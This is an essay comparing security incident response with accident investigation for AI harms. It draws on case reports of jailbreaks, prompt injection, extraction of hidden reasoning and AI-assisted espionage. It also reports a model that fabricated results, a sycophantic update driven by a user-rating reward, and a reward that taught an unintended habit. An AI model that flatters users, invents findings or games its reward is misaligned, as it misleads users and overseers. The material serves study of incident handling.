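# Security Incident Response and AI Failures Without an Attacker

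## What do security response and accident investigation each assume?

Security incident response is the organised work of detecting, containing, removing and recovering from an event that threatens a system's confidentiality, integrity or availability. It developed to deal with intruders, and many of its practices make sense only if there is one. A learning investigation, the kind that follows an air crash, examines how an event became possible and how to prevent it, without assigning blame. Organisations that build or run AI systems need both, because an AI system can do much the same harm with or without an attacker.

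In two invented cases, a bank's customer-service chatbot shows a caller a stranger's address and loan balance, and a clinic's chatbot shows a patient someone else's test results. An intruder stole a bank employee's login a month ago and has been extracting customer records through the chatbot. The caller saw a side effect of that theft. Nobody broke in at the clinic, where a software update mixes up the sessions of patients who log in at the same moment, but only when the service is busy.

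On the first morning, neither organisation knows whether it has been attacked, yet the two need different advice. If the bank announces what it has found, it also informs the intruder. The clinic has no intruder, so its silence would only keep information from its patients and the other clinics that run the same software.

### The response cycle and its opponent

*Incident Response Recommendations and Considerations for Cybersecurity Risk Management* (Nelson, Rekhi and colleagues, 2025) is revision 3, the current version, of SP 800-61, the incident response guidance from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST). It groups the work under six functions. Govern, Identify and Protect cover preparation: setting policy, knowing what the organisation owns and what threatens it, and putting safeguards in place. Detect, Respond and Recover cover the response itself. Lessons from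 all six feed into continuous improvement. The 2012 version put the lessons at the end of a cycle, which suited a time when teams usually finished with an incident in a day or two, but recovery now often takes weeks or months.

This guidance's definition of an incident does not strictly require an attacker. It covers anything that endangers information or an information system "without lawful authority", and also violations of law or security policy, so the clinic's leak could well qualify. But all seven of the guidance's examples involve an attacker doing something. *800-61 and potential updates for AI cybersecurity incidents* (Nelson, 2026), a set of slides on how the guidance might change for AI, also limits its scope to cybersecurity incidents.

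Even when preparing for incidents, security responders assume an adversary, a person or group that intends harm and adapts to the defender's response. Nelson and colleagues remind organisations that they have no direct control over their adversaries' techniques and that another incident is inevitable. They give high priority to threat intelligence, processed information about who attacks and how. This information is worth collecting only if attackers reuse their methods from one victim to the next.

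Detection relies on the same premise. Defenders look for anomalies and for indicators of compromise, which are traces of an intruder, such as an address, account or file, that others can search for elsewhere. *Indicators of Compromise* (Paine, 2023), an Internet Engineering Task Force document, explains that an indicator can take a lot of work to find but fits in a line of text, and once shared it may protect thousands of organisations, including small firms with few security staff. Defenders can also check old logs for a new indicator and find break-ins they missed earlier.

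How long an indicator stays useful depends on how hard it is for the attacker to change. Paine ranks indicators by this difficulty in a "pyramid of pain". File hashes, short fingerprints computed from a file's contents, are at the bottom. They almost never cause false alarms, but they stop working as soon as the attacker makes a trivial change to the file. Network addresses and domain names are a little harder to replace. Above them are the traces an attack leaves on machines and networks, then the attacker's tools, and finally the attacker's methods. Methods are very hard for an attacker to change, but defenders need real effort to work them out and more easily confuse them with innocent activity.

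The clinic has nothing to put in this pyramid, because the traces its fault left in the logs lead to a piece of code rather than an intruder. A search for known intruders would find nothing, but that would be weak evidence that there was no intruder, since the search would also miss one whose traces nobody has listed yet.

The response itself comes next and includes containment, which means stopping an incident from spreading before anyone fully knows its cause. Nelson and colleagues say most incidents need some form of containment, and suggest letting security software do some of it automatically, for instance by moving a compromised machine to an isolated network. Defenders contain an incident before they understand it because an intruder left alone may use the time to gain wider access or reach other systems.

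The same opponent also gives defenders a reason to hold back, though. Some organisations steer an intruder into a sealed-off environment and watch, which yields evidence but delays containment. Nelson and colleagues call the delay dangerous and want the legal department to hear of the plan first. CISA, the US cybersecurity agency, and its counterparts in Australia, Canada, New Zealand and the United Kingdom warn against haste in much of *Technical Approaches to Uncovering and Remediating Malicious Activity* (2020). They advise responders to collect logs and other evidence first, and then to act without tipping off the intruder. An administrator who hurriedly resets a few passwords or blocks an address may only prompt the intruder to use other accounts, cover their tracks or do something worse, such as setting off ransomware. The agencies also tell responders to talk over a separate channel,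 presumably because the intruder may be reading the usual one.

The two documents together qualify the rule "contain first". They support saving the evidence, containing the attack without warning, and working out the rest afterwards, with a judgement in each case about how long to watch before containing. Responders act quickly and quietly because they believe an attacker will react to what they do. The clinic should also switch its chatbot off quickly, because patients suffer for every hour that it runs. But it has no reason to do so quietly, since a bug does not react to being investigated.

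Once the spread has stopped, responders reconstruct the sequence of events and look for the weaknesses and threat actors involved. Nelson and colleagues want them to search other likely targets too, because an intruder found in one place may be active in others. They also want only authorised staff to see the records, which can describe exploited weaknesses and name users who may have done something improper. Responders keep evidence with a possible prosecution in mind. During recovery, they check backups and restored systems for indicators of compromise before using them, in case the intruder left a way back in. Against a very skilled intruder, they may have to replace the hardware. Some of this, such as having reliable backups, would help the clinic, but looking for signs of an intruder would be wasted effort.

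### An inquiry with no opponent

Aviation accident investigation starts from different assumptions. The International Civil Aviation Organization (ICAO), a United Nations agency, sets out how states investigate accidents in Annex 13 to the Chicago Convention. SKYbrary's *ICAO Laws and Regulations* (2022) quotes the rule on an investigation's purpose. The sole objective is to prevent accidents and incidents, and "it is not the purpose of this activity to apportion blame or liability". According to AIN's *Aviation Heeds Lessons from ICAO Annex 13* (2023), the Annex calls on each state to have an independent investigating authority that can withstand political pressure. The authority sends its final report to the main states involved, to any state whose citizens were killed or seriously injured, and to any state that helped. It also sends ICAO a copy if the aircraft's maximum take-off weight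 is 5,700 kilograms or more, which covers practically all commercial flying. The report, which is the intended product of the investigation, also goes to the public.

Accident investigation assumes that no opponent will read its findings and adapt to them. Ice on a wing, for example, does not behave differently after investigators publish a report about it. Investigators can therefore take their time, show their reasoning and invite correction.

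Accident investigators can also interview the people involved, who often know most about what happened. A security team can't count on such help from its most important witness, the attacker, who is hiding. *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI* (Wei and Heim, 2026) reviews incident reporting in nine US industries and singles out the Aviation Safety Reporting System as the gold standard for voluntary reports. The Federal Aviation Administration, which regulates the airlines, had NASA run the system because NASA does not regulate them and can guarantee anonymity and offer some protection from liability. The National Transportation Safety Board, which investigates accidents, also has no regulatory power. It lets outside parties take part in investigations, which gives them access to the information and so a reason to join. Wei and Heim found few systems that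 pursue both learning and accountability, since people who expect a fine do not come forward. The staff policy that accompanies this approach, "just culture", protects people who make honest mistakes and punishes only reckless or intentional acts.

Investigators also look for different things. *Human error* (Reason, 2000), written by a psychologist for doctors, separates two ways of explaining a mishap. The person approach attributes it to forgetfulness, inattention or moral weakness in the nurse or surgeon who slipped. The system approach focuses on the conditions in which people work and tries to build defences that catch errors or soften their effects. It rests on a distinction between active errors and latent conditions, which *Understanding adverse events* (Reason, 1995) had already applied to health care. Active errors are unsafe acts by people in direct contact with the patient, aircraft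 or machine, and their effects show almost at once. Latent conditions are weaknesses that designers and managers built in earlier, often much earlier, and that have no visible effect until a local event triggers them.

In the clinic's case, the engineer who released the faulty update made the active error. The latent conditions include the lack of testing under heavy load and a design that kept every patient's session in one shared store. If the clinic only dismisses the engineer, both conditions remain and can contribute to another failure. *Individual and Collective Mindfulness*, a text in the same tradition, describes organisations that instead praise or even reward staff who report their own errors and near misses, and that treat what looks like an isolated failure as the combined result of many earlier causes.

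Medicine is a less settled example than aviation. Reason described the person approach as medicine's long-standing and widespread tradition, and he was arguing for a change. Helmreich (2000), in *On error management*, noted that air crashes are rare, highly visible and often kill many people, and that exhaustive investigation, public reports and remedial action follow. Accidents in health care usually hurt one patient at a time, and the Institute of Medicine's *To Err Is Human* (2000) observed that hardly anyone notices them outside a few celebrated cases. Aviation's openness may owe much to the visibility of its crashes. A chatbot that harms its users one by one is more like a hospital than an airline in this respect, so it would be unwise to expect the AI industry to adopt aviation's habits unless somebody insists on them.

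Aviation does have a procedure for when its premise fails. San Marino's rules for accident investigation, the Aircraft Registry's *CAR ACC Rev 05* (2021), include one step for informing the aviation security authorities and a separate one for coordinating with the courts.

### When secrecy pays

An account of what caused an incident helps people who want to prevent another one, but it may also help people who want to cause one. If such people exist and don't already know what the account would tell them, secrecy allows time to repair the weakness. When nobody is trying to cause another incident, secrecy has no such benefit, and others who run the same system lose the chance to fix it before it hurts someone. Wei and Heim make the same distinction, saying that sharing security vulnerabilities carries risks while sharing safety hazards is critical to learning.

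*When it comes to AI incidents*, a post on the OECD's AI policy site, says roughly that security professionals can discuss a weakness widely if many attackers already know about it, but that a weakness few attackers know about is better kept quiet until there is a patch. The post also warns that when security professionals demand detailed attack documentation for a robotics accident or a human rights case, they risk obscuring what matters about it, because there was no attack to document.

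This argument is sound within its limits, but the case for secrecy is weaker than it looks, even when there is an adversary. Nelson and colleagues point out that attackers spend money developing or buying their methods, so defenders who share ways of detecting those methods lower the return on that money. Paine adds that removing the context from an indicator before sharing it can make it much less useful to the recipient. Paine also reports from experience that people censor themselves more in large groups and in groups without strong trust.

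Openness also carries a risk, because someone may be able to trigger on purpose a weakness that first appeared by accident. If the clinic publishes every detail of its fault while other clinics still run the faulty version, a malicious reader could try to bring about the same conditions there. It seems right to wait briefly until the other clinics have the repair, then publish in full. Such a delay needs an end and a specific reason, and a policy of "We do not discuss incidents" has neither.

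Security defenders also share information outside their own organisations. The five-country document on handling intrusions is public. Paine recounts that in November 2021 American, Australian and British agencies issued a joint advisory on APT33, a group that the industry considers state-sponsored, describing its methods and listing further indicators to search for. Nelson and colleagues ask for an after-action report on each incident, an analysis of underlying or systemic root causes, and the sharing of lessons as soon as they are learned. Defenders exchange a great deal through sector bodies (ISACs), using labels (the Traffic Light Protocol) that limit how far a recipient may pass the information on.

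Aviation also keeps some information back. Annex 13 has a rule on the non-disclosure of investigation records, and ICAO says that safety information is protected from inappropriate use so that it stays available. Aviation withholds records so that witnesses will keep talking, whereas security teams do so to keep opponents from learning. By default, a security team restricts what it knows until there is a case for release, while an accident investigator publishes the findings and needs a reason to withhold anything.

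### Kinds of harm from AI systems

AI systems produce harms that fall on both sides of this divide, and the names for them are easy to mix up.

- A jailbreak is input by which a user gets a model to do what its developer trained or told it to refuse. Someone might coax a chatbot into giving weapons advice that it normally withholds.
- Prompt injection means instructions hidden in material that an AI system reads, which it follows as if its user had given them. An assistant that summarises email might open a planted message and send private files to a stranger.
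- Data poisoning is the deliberate placing of material in training data to change how the resulting model behaves. A near relative appears in *When it comes to AI incidents*: image searches for "Jewish baby strollers" returned antisemitic pictures, allegedly after a hate-speech campaign. The fit is loose, since a search index is not a training set.
- Misuse is the use of a working AI system by a person for a harmful or forbidden purpose. Wei and Heim cite a financial scam that took $25.6 million with the help of such systems.
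- Spontaneous failure is harmful behaviour of an AI system that no adversary or misuser brought about; official texts often call it "malfunction". *When it comes to AI incidents* lists a traffic camera that took the writing on a pedestrian's shirt for a number plate, after which British officials fined somebody who had nothing to do with it.

Only the traffic camera is a natural subject for an accident investigator. The table sets out what each profession would do by default.

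| | Security incident response | Accident investigation |
|---|---|---|
| Aim | Stop the adversary, remove their access, restore service | Find out how the event became possible and prevent the next one |
| First action | Save evidence and contain, without alerting the intruder | Protect the evidence and put an independent authority in charge |
| Evidence | Logs, files and indicators of compromise, which the adversary may have altered | Physical and recorded evidence, and accounts from people willing to help |
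| Treatment of people | The person behind the event is an opponent; staff may come under suspicion | Those involved are witnesses, and their errors lead back to latent conditions |
| Publication | Restricted, with advisories when release helps defenders more than attackers | A public final report, with some underlying records protected |

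## Which AI harms suit a response built around an attacker?

A response built around an attacker is best suited to organised misuse. A group that uses an AI model to break into companies or run fake social media accounts has a purpose. It reuses its tools and accounts, so indicators are useful against it, and it changes its behaviour when it notices that someone is watching, so a quiet investigation is useful too.

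The US government's draft categories, however, group misuse with malfunction rather than with attacks. In *AI Incident Management*, a set of slides for a NIST workshop, Raunak and Cihon (2026) propose two kinds of AI incident. One covers attacks on AI systems, such as prompt injection, data poisoning and model theft, and the other covers harm from misuse or malfunction. The second kind therefore includes both a state that runs hacking operations through several accounts and a chatbot that invents facts. This grouping is reasonable for measuring harm, since in both cases the AI system contributed to the damage without having been compromised, but it is a poor guide for responders. The hackers may read the developer's announcement and open new accounts, but an announcement has no effect on the chatbot's behavior.

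### From a suspicious request to a public report

Large AI developers employ investigators who look for organised misuse of their own models. Their work often begins with an automated signal. *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026), a report from Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude models, describes a case from May 2026. A classifier, which is a program that checks requests for signs of forbidden use, blocked a request for help with a grant application for research that aimed to alter how the chikungunya virus spreads and evades immunity. The request had already been stopped, but the research was to take place at a military research institute, so the investigators looked into who had sent it. They found a platform that gave dozens of life scientists covert access to AI models from regions where Anthropic offers no service.

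Some misuse is hard for a classifier to detect from individual requests. A Russian buyer of goods with military uses asked Claude for price quotes, tender documents and supplier searches. Each request looked ordinary, and only the pattern across many of them showed what the buyer was doing.

Investigators then look for other accounts that belong to the same people. OpenAI's *PRC-linked influence operations are targeting AI debates in the US* (2026) describes two clusters of ChatGPT accounts that the company banned and that probably originated in China. Users in one cluster produced posts that blamed data centres for rising electricity bills. Users in the other attacked US tariffs and technology policy. Both groups wrote their requests in Simplified Chinese and used VPNs, which hide a user's location. On X, accounts that posted the tariff material and accounts that spread a false story about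 leaked ChatGPT data had quoted the same unrelated post within a few hours of each other, and OpenAI judged that they were probably one network. It also found an image that an older Chinese operation had shared, but judged this too little to establish a connection.

None of these signs proves much alone, since many innocent people write in Chinese through a VPN. But following them can uncover much more of an operation. OpenAI's *Disrupting a new covert influence campaign from Russia* (2026) describes an inquiry that began with some AI-generated social media posts and led to a supposed expert institute in Israel, with a website full of copied academic work and an index that presented Russia favorably.

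Next, the developer bans the accounts, adjusts its classifiers to catch similar activity, and tells other people who can act. How much it tells them depends on what they can do with the information. For example, Anthropic investigated a China-based studio that ran more than 20 dating apps. The studio advertised the apps as fully human, but about three in four profiles were AI personas. In two weeks of April 2026, investigators counted over 4,700 personas talking with at least 25,000 people. Anthropic published the web domains and network addresses it believed the studio controlled, since anyone can search for those. It sent Apple and Google the indicators specific to their app stores, such as the names the studio had published its apps under, and it informed the other AI companies whose models the studio had used for other tasks.

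The public report usually comes last. According to CNA's *Russian fake think-tank with real employees exposed in 'most complex' influence operation*, OpenAI announced on 8 October 2026 that it had banned accounts behind a Russian campaign in Latin America. The operators had set up a fake research centre and hired local people, who apparently did not know who they were working for. OpenAI rated the campaign Category 5 on a scale for the impact of influence operations, because politicians in several countries had probably commented publicly as a result. Category 5 is the second-highest level and the highest OpenAI had yet assigned. The company did not disclose how many accounts were involved. It also passed information to the authorities, according to Business Today's *OpenAI bans Russian and Iranian accounts over AI powered fake news campaigns*.

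Investigators in such a case have to doubt even what the operators wrote for themselves. The Russian group's internal reports claimed credit for events it had nothing to do with, and its members asked ChatGPT to find more incidents to claim. An accident investigator may find mistakes in a maintenance log, but seldom has to ask whether the mechanic invented the work to impress an employer.

### GTG-1002 and the missing indicators

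Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025) describes the best-known disruption of this kind. In mid-September 2025, the company detected a group using Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, to break into organisations. Anthropic calls the group GTG-1002 and considers it Chinese and state-sponsored. The group targeted roughly 30 organisations, including technology companies, banks, chemical manufacturers and government agencies, and Anthropic confirmed a handful of successful intrusions.

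Over the next ten days Anthropic mapped the operation, banned accounts as it identified them, notified affected organisations and worked with the authorities. Banning accounts one by one risks warning the people behind the rest, which the five-country guidance on intrusions tells responders to avoid. But leaving every account open for ten days would have let the group keep breaking into other organisations. Speed probably matters more for a developer whose product is being used to attack others than for a company watching an intruder on its own network.

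Anthropic estimated that the model carried out 80 to 90 percent of the tactical work. The company inferred this share from the pace and volume of requests, which peaked at several operations per second, too fast for a person typing. The figure is a poor measure of control, because people chose the targets and approved the important steps, including when to start a break-in and what to steal. Outsiders can't check the estimate because Anthropic holds the logs.

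The campaign also included a spontaneous failure that happened to help the victims. Claude often overstated its findings and sometimes made them up, for instance by claiming to have obtained passwords that did not work, so the operators had to verify its results. Investigators trying to learn from the failure would want to know why Claude did this, but the security response could succeed without an answer.

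Security researchers complained that the report gave them no usable indicators of compromise, and its thirteen pages list none. Indicators might have been less useful here than in other cases, because the group relied mostly on freely available tools that professional testers also use, so a file fingerprint would have pointed to many innocent people. But a company that was never on Anthropic's list of victims could have searched its old logs for the addresses from which the group operated. The complaint seems justified, at least for the indicators Anthropic could have released without harming an investigation.

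Anthropic has since partly addressed this complaint, whether or not in response to it. The September 2026 report lists indicators for several cases that other defenders can search for, including attackers' network addresses and the messaging groups they used.

They may not have it for long. In the same report, Anthropic describes GTG-20006, a group whose behaviour fits Russian state espionage. It targeted more than 20 organisations, mainly in Ukraine and elsewhere in Europe. The group used AI agents to check whether security products had detected its malware and to rebuild any that had been detected. This automation makes file fingerprints go out of date even faster. If other groups adopt it, defenders will have to rely more on descriptions of how attackers behave.

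### When the user's intent is unclear

The security routine works well against a group that is plainly running an operation, but it gives much less guidance about a single person who writes disturbing things to a chatbot.

In June 2025 OpenAI's automated system detected violent content in a ChatGPT account. Human reviewers considered whether the user had broken the rules and whether to inform the police. They banned the account but did not refer the user to the police. O'Leary (2026), OpenAI's vice president of global policy, later explained in a letter to Canada's AI minister that the reviewers had seen no credible and imminent planning. The account belonged to an 18-year-old in Tumbler Ridge, British Columbia. Canadian police allege that in February 2026 she killed eight people there and injured about 25 before taking her own life, according to Bloomberg's *OpenAI Flagged Canada Suspect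 Eight Months Before Mass Shooting* (2026).

About a dozen OpenAI employees debated at the time whether to notify the police, according to company sources cited in a Wall Street Journal report, which Particle News summarised in *OpenAI Banned Tumbler Ridge Suspect’s ChatGPT Account in 2025, Didn’t Alert Police*. The chats had described scenarios of gun violence over several days. OpenAI contacted the Royal Canadian Mounted Police after the attack.

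O'Leary's letter of 26 February describes OpenAI's changes. Mental health and behavioural experts now help assess difficult cases. The criteria for referral are more flexible, because a user may pose an imminent risk without telling ChatGPT the target, means and timing of an attack. O'Leary writes that OpenAI would refer the account under these criteria if it were discovered today. The company also promised a direct contact for Canadian police, better detection of people who return after a ban, and periodic reviews of the thresholds in its automated systems.

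Two details in the letter deserve more attention than the new criteria. OpenAI had begun refining those criteria with experts "several months" earlier, so probably before the attack, but O'Leary does not mention any review of accounts it had already banned. Security teams routinely search old logs when they learn of a new indicator, and a company that loosens its referral threshold could similarly review its most serious past bans. The attacker had also opened a second ChatGPT account, which OpenAI discovered only after the authorities released her name, so the ban on her first account had not stopped her from using the service.

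A referral might not have prevented the killings. Eight months passed between the ban and the attack, and it's unclear what the police would have done with a report about violent chats. Anyone judging the reviewers' decision now also knows that an attack followed, which the reviewers didn't know at the time.

Privacy is a serious objection to much wider referral. People tell chatbots about their anger, their illnesses and the novels they are writing, and very few of those who describe violence will commit any. Suppose, using invented numbers, that 100 million people use a chatbot and 100 of them are planning an attack. A filter that catches 90 of those 100 and wrongly flags only one in 10,000 other users would produce about 10,000 false alarms, so fewer than one alert in a hundred would concern a real planner. Human review can shorten the list, but only if employees read thousands of private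 conversations. People wrongly reported may find armed police at the door during a mental health crisis, and others may stop asking for help. A global company also has to decide which police forces it trusts, since a state that persecutes dissidents may call their plans violent too.

O'Leary acknowledges the conflict between privacy and public safety but doesn't say how many mistaken reports would be acceptable. The more flexible standard still seems defensible for threats to life, because under the old one people were less likely to be reported if they left the details out. Whether it works better depends on how many people OpenAI refers and how many of those reports the police find useful. O'Leary's letter commits the company to work on transparency about its reporting to police, and publishing those figures would be a good start.

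Intent can also be hard to judge when the users are scientists. In five biology cases from 2026, Anthropic found researchers using Claude for work on viruses or toxins that could serve medicine or weapons. It banned accounts, in some cases for evading its regional restrictions, but said it was not claiming that the scientists intended harm. It withheld their institutions and countries, and the specific agents and techniques, partly so that nobody would be hurt as a result of the report. A review of 30 days of activity linked to adversarial state institutions found roughly 35 research efforts, most of them ordinary civilian science. Anthropic concluded that a classifier cannot reliably detect intent in such work, and that only verified users should have access to the most advanced biological capabilities. That rule can be applied without first deciding whether a scientist is an adversary.

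### Jailbreaks are only partly a security matter

Someone who jailbreaks a model to get forbidden help is an adversary who tries a method, watches the result and tries again. Anthropic describes an unauthorised lab that sent Claude more than 12,000 requests, each with a different technique, to find out which would make the model reveal its hidden reasoning. Most failed, but the lab used the few that worked in a much larger campaign to train its own model. If someone had published those few, other labs could have skipped the search, so there is a good case for keeping a method secret while it still works.

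But the 12,000 attempts also revealed a weakness in the model. When the same request succeeds for one user after another, the problem is in how the model behaves, and it remains after the developer bans those users. Anthropic gives a rough measure of this kind of weakness from another case, in which an Iranian user was building surveillance software. Claude refused nine in ten of the openly malicious requests, but it refused less consistently when the user broke the work into smaller parts. Closing that user's accounts did not make Claude's refusals more consistent.

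The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body through which AI developers exchange safety information, makes a similar distinction. Its slides in NIST's *Information Sharing, Incident Reporting, and Incident Response for Frontier AI Risks* (2026) list jailbreaks among model vulnerabilities and weaknesses, and put indicators of cyber threats under a separate heading for threats. After a serious jailbreak, a developer therefore has to deal with the person responsible, which security staff know how to do, and find out why the jailbreak worked, which is closer to accident investigation.

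A conventional search for intruders would have found little in a campaign that OpenAI disclosed in September 2026. OpenAI's *Disrupting a coordinated model-distillation campaign* reports that the operators got at protected reasoning, the model's internal record of how it works through a task, by manipulating their interactions with the model. The company says they broke no encryption, compromised no database and had no direct access to stored conversations.

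OpenAI later changed the safeguards themselves. OpenAI's *Combatting adversarial distillation* describes an internal test in which automated attackers tried to recover reasoning from an earlier request. They succeeded in 54.0 percent of attempts against GPT-6 Astra with its original safeguards and in 0.2 percent against GPT-6.2 Astra with updated ones. OpenAI was testing its own products, and because the model changed along with the safeguards, the test doesn't show how much of the drop came from the safeguards alone. But bans could not have caused the drop, because the test measures how often attackers succeed once they have access to the model.

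Developers also want to hear about jailbreaks before criminals use them. OpenAI and Anthropic have both run bounty schemes that pay outside testers for finding a way past a model's safeguards and reporting it privately. Testers can also report a jailbreak privately without a reward. Private reporting gives the developer time to work on a repair without revealing the method to people who would copy it. But unless the developer shares the details, other researchers can't check whether the repair worked or whether the same method succeeds against a competitor's model.

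A company also can't assume that everyone who reports a flaw means well. One of the criminals in Anthropic's September report claimed to have collected bounties of $2,000 and $5,000 from two companies that he or she had also broken into and extorted. The same person apparently searched other people's bounty submissions for information about targets. The bounties were for ordinary software flaws, but a bounty program for jailbreaks could attract similar people.

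A reasonable policy would keep the working text of a jailbreak private but publish the type of weakness, the models affected, and how often attacks succeeded before and after the fix. OpenAI's figures on protected reasoning come close to this. Success rates are much more useful to customers and regulators than to people trying to copy the attack.

### How much a ban achieves

Banned users often come back. After Anthropic closed the accounts behind the covert platform for life scientists, the operator regained access within days and was developing the platform from new accounts within weeks. When Anthropic banned a pool of nearly 5,000 fraudulent accounts that it attributes to the Chinese company Alibaba, the traffic quickly moved to another pool. OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* (2025) reports that an influence operation, probably from Russia, also returned. OpenAI was acting against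 thousands to tens of thousands of accounts a week for copying its models without authorisation, according to Asianet Newsable's *OpenAI Strengthens AI Model Safeguards Against Unauthorised Attacks*.

Users can also switch to other models. The platform for life scientists began sending biology requests to models with looser safeguards, and its operators tested that those requests no longer reached Claude. OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* (2026) notes that attackers may use different AI models at different stages, so one company may see only part of an operation. Nobody can ban a person from an open-weight model, which anyone can download and run on their own computers. OpenAI reported in June 2026 that a Chinese strategy for covert online operations emphasises such models. A China-based researcher who used Claude to build targeting software for electronic warfare also ran a self-hosted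 model alongside Claude.

Stolen credentials make enforcement harder still. A French-speaking hacktivist ran a month-long campaign against European political parties and media using only stolen API keys, the codes that let a customer's software use a model. The activity appeared under the names of the keys' owners, so a developer that cut off those accounts without looking further would have punished the owners instead of the hacktivist.

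Bans still have some use. A group that has to replace thousands of accounts loses time and money, and a less determined one may give up. Restrictions can also push users towards weaker tools. A researcher planning bird flu experiments used older, weaker Claude models because the safeguards on better ones blocked the work. Anthropic estimates that the researcher gained much less as a result, which is plausible, although the company is assessing its own safeguards.

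The companies mostly publish counts of their own actions. *Mapping AI-enabled cyber threats* (Guru, Moix and Klein, 2026) analysed 832 accounts that Anthropic had banned for malicious cyber activity in a year. That count measures how much misuse the company found, but not how many break-ins the bans prevented, since some of those users will have carried on with another account or another model. OpenAI's ratings of influence operations have a similar limit, because they describe how far a campaign spread and not what the ban changed. OpenAI found that most posts from its two Chinese clusters had attracted little or no attention, so there may have been little harm left to prevent.

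There is little independent evidence of how much acting against attackers helps the people they target, and it would be hard to collect without the companies' help. Researchers would need to follow banned groups across several providers and compare their activity before and after the bans, including on platforms that AI developers don't own. Social media companies and the victims of intrusions hold some of that information. Until someone combines it, a developer can show that it acted against an attacker, but can hardly show how much this helped the attacker's targets.

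## What does an investigation of a spontaneous AI failure need?

Banning accounts does nothing about a failure that no user caused. In April 2025 OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, a model behind ChatGPT, that made it flatter people and agree with them too readily. There was no intruder to remove, and other companies had no indicators of compromise to search for. OpenAI contained the problem within days by restoring the previous version. But the company still needed to find out why the new version flattered people, because otherwise the next update could have done the same.

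A spontaneous failure may result from something the developer did with good intentions, such as adding a reward to training, choosing a dataset or deciding that a product was ready. Investigators can learn little about such choices from access logs and malware scans. They have to work out what changed between a version that behaved well and one that didn't, then test which changes contributed to the failure.

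### A flattering update

According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the GPT-4o update reached users on 24 and 25 April. Besides complimenting users, the sycophantic model validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse, which OpenAI recognised as a safety concern. By Sunday 27 April, the company could see that something was wrong. It changed the model's standing instructions that night and began restoring the old version on Monday.

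OpenAI had tested the update before release. Its automated tests generally looked good, and people seemed to like the update in an A/B test, which gives a new version to a small share of users and compares the results. But no test in the launch process measured sycophancy. Some of the experts who try out each model by hand said that its behaviour "felt" slightly off. OpenAI went with the test results over their impression and later called this the wrong decision.

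The failure probably came from the model's training. Developers train a chat model partly by reinforcement learning, in which the model writes answers, several reward signals score them, and high-scoring answers become more likely. The update added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. People sometimes prefer an answer that agrees with them, so this reward probably favoured flattery. OpenAI believes that the new reward and other changes, each of which had looked beneficial alone, together weakened the main reward signal that had kept sycophancy in check. The company called this an early assessment and reported no experiment that undid the changes one at a time, so the explanation is plausible but unproven.

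OpenAI then began adding sycophancy tests to its launch process. It promised to hold back a release over bad behaviour even when A/B tests look good, to try some models on volunteers first, and to announce even small updates.

In a shorter post earlier that week, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI had attributed the problem to giving too much weight to short-term feedback and had not mentioned the testers' doubts. The later account is much more useful to other developers because they can check whether they, too, overrule their testers when the metrics look good.

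### Three overlapping bugs

In August 2025, users began to complain that Claude's answers had got worse. Anthropic's *A postmortem of three recent issues* (2025) traces the decline to three bugs in the infrastructure that runs the models.

A routing bug sent some short requests to servers meant for very long ones. From 5 August it affected about 0.8 percent of requests to the model Sonnet 4. On 29 August Anthropic made a routine change to how it spread traffic across servers, and the share rose to 16 percent in the worst hour. About 30 percent of the people who used Claude Code in this period had at least one message go to the wrong kind of server. Their follow-up messages were likely to go to the same server, so some users were badly affected while others noticed nothing.

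A wrong setting introduced on 25 August occasionally caused models to insert characters that made no sense, such as Thai script in an answer to an English question.

The remaining bug had a longer history. In December 2024 Anthropic's engineers found that their system sometimes dropped the most probable next word, and they added a workaround. In August 2025 they rewrote the code and removed the workaround, believing they had fixed the cause. But the workaround had also been hiding a deeper error in the software that quickly picks out the most probable words, and this software now sometimes returned completely wrong results. That error was a latent design flaw, the software counterpart of Reason's latent conditions.

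Anthropic's tests missed the decline, partly because Claude often recovers from an isolated mistake. The three bugs caused different symptoms on different platforms, so the complaints didn't point to a single cause. Privacy rules also slowed the work by limiting engineers' access to conversations that users had not submitted as feedback. Anthropic fixed the routing, reversed the faulty setting and replaced the quick calculation with an exact one. It also developed tests that better distinguish working from broken versions and promised to run them continuously on the live service. Although it couldn't reproduce the word-picking bug on Sonnet 4, it reversed the change there too, which was sensible containment even without a confirmed cause.

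Users noticed both failures after the companies' own tests had missed them. Like a pilot's account in an air investigation, their reports help investigators work out what happened. Developers have a practical reason to be open about a problem while they are still looking for the cause, because users who know what the company is looking for can send better examples.

### Goblins, and another round of complaints

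OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (2026) gives a more convincing account of a cause, though for a much less serious problem. OpenAI's models had begun to mention goblins and gremlins, and the report says that use of "goblin" in ChatGPT rose by 175 percent after the launch of GPT-5.1.

The investigators first looked at where the word "goblin" appeared. Users could choose a "Nerdy" personality for ChatGPT, which accounted for 2.5 percent of responses but 66.7 percent of goblin mentions. The investigators then compared answers to the same training tasks with and without mentions of the creatures. In 76.2 percent of the datasets they checked, the reward meant to encourage the Nerdy style tended to give higher scores to answers that mentioned them. Mentions also rose at nearly the same relative rate when the model had no Nerdy instructions, so the habit had apparently spread beyond the personality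 that earned the reward. The investigators found many more goblin mentions in the data used to train GPT-5.5, and OpenAI thinks that reusing a model's own answers as training data reinforces such habits.

OpenAI removed the reward and filtered the data. But GPT-5.5 had started training before anyone found the cause, so the company had to add an instruction to suppress the model's mentions of goblins. A learning investigation therefore has deadlines too, since a harmful habit could pass into the next model while people are still studying it. A habit like deception would probably also be harder to trace, because investigators can't find it by searching for a keyword as they can with "goblin".

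Anthropic received another round of complaints in spring 2026, mainly about its programming tool. *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports* identifies three product changes. In March the company lowered the default amount of reasoning to make the tool faster, and a separate bug kept deleting the model's earlier reasoning from some sessions. In April it added an instruction to keep answers short. Engineers found the effect of that instruction by removing lines from the model's instructions to see what each one did, and one test showed a 3 percent drop in performance. An inquiry that looked only for bugs would have missed the lower reasoning setting, which was a deliberate decision that Anthropic later called the wrong tradeoff.

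A published review is more useful if the company later checks whether its remedies worked. Anthropic told Fortune (2026) that it had documented the causes in full, and rejected any suggestion that it had not been transparent. Its account is detailed. But about six months after Anthropic promised more sensitive tests, its tests again failed at first to reproduce the problems users were reporting. The new faults were in a different part of the product, which partly excuses the failure.

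### Three places to look for a cause

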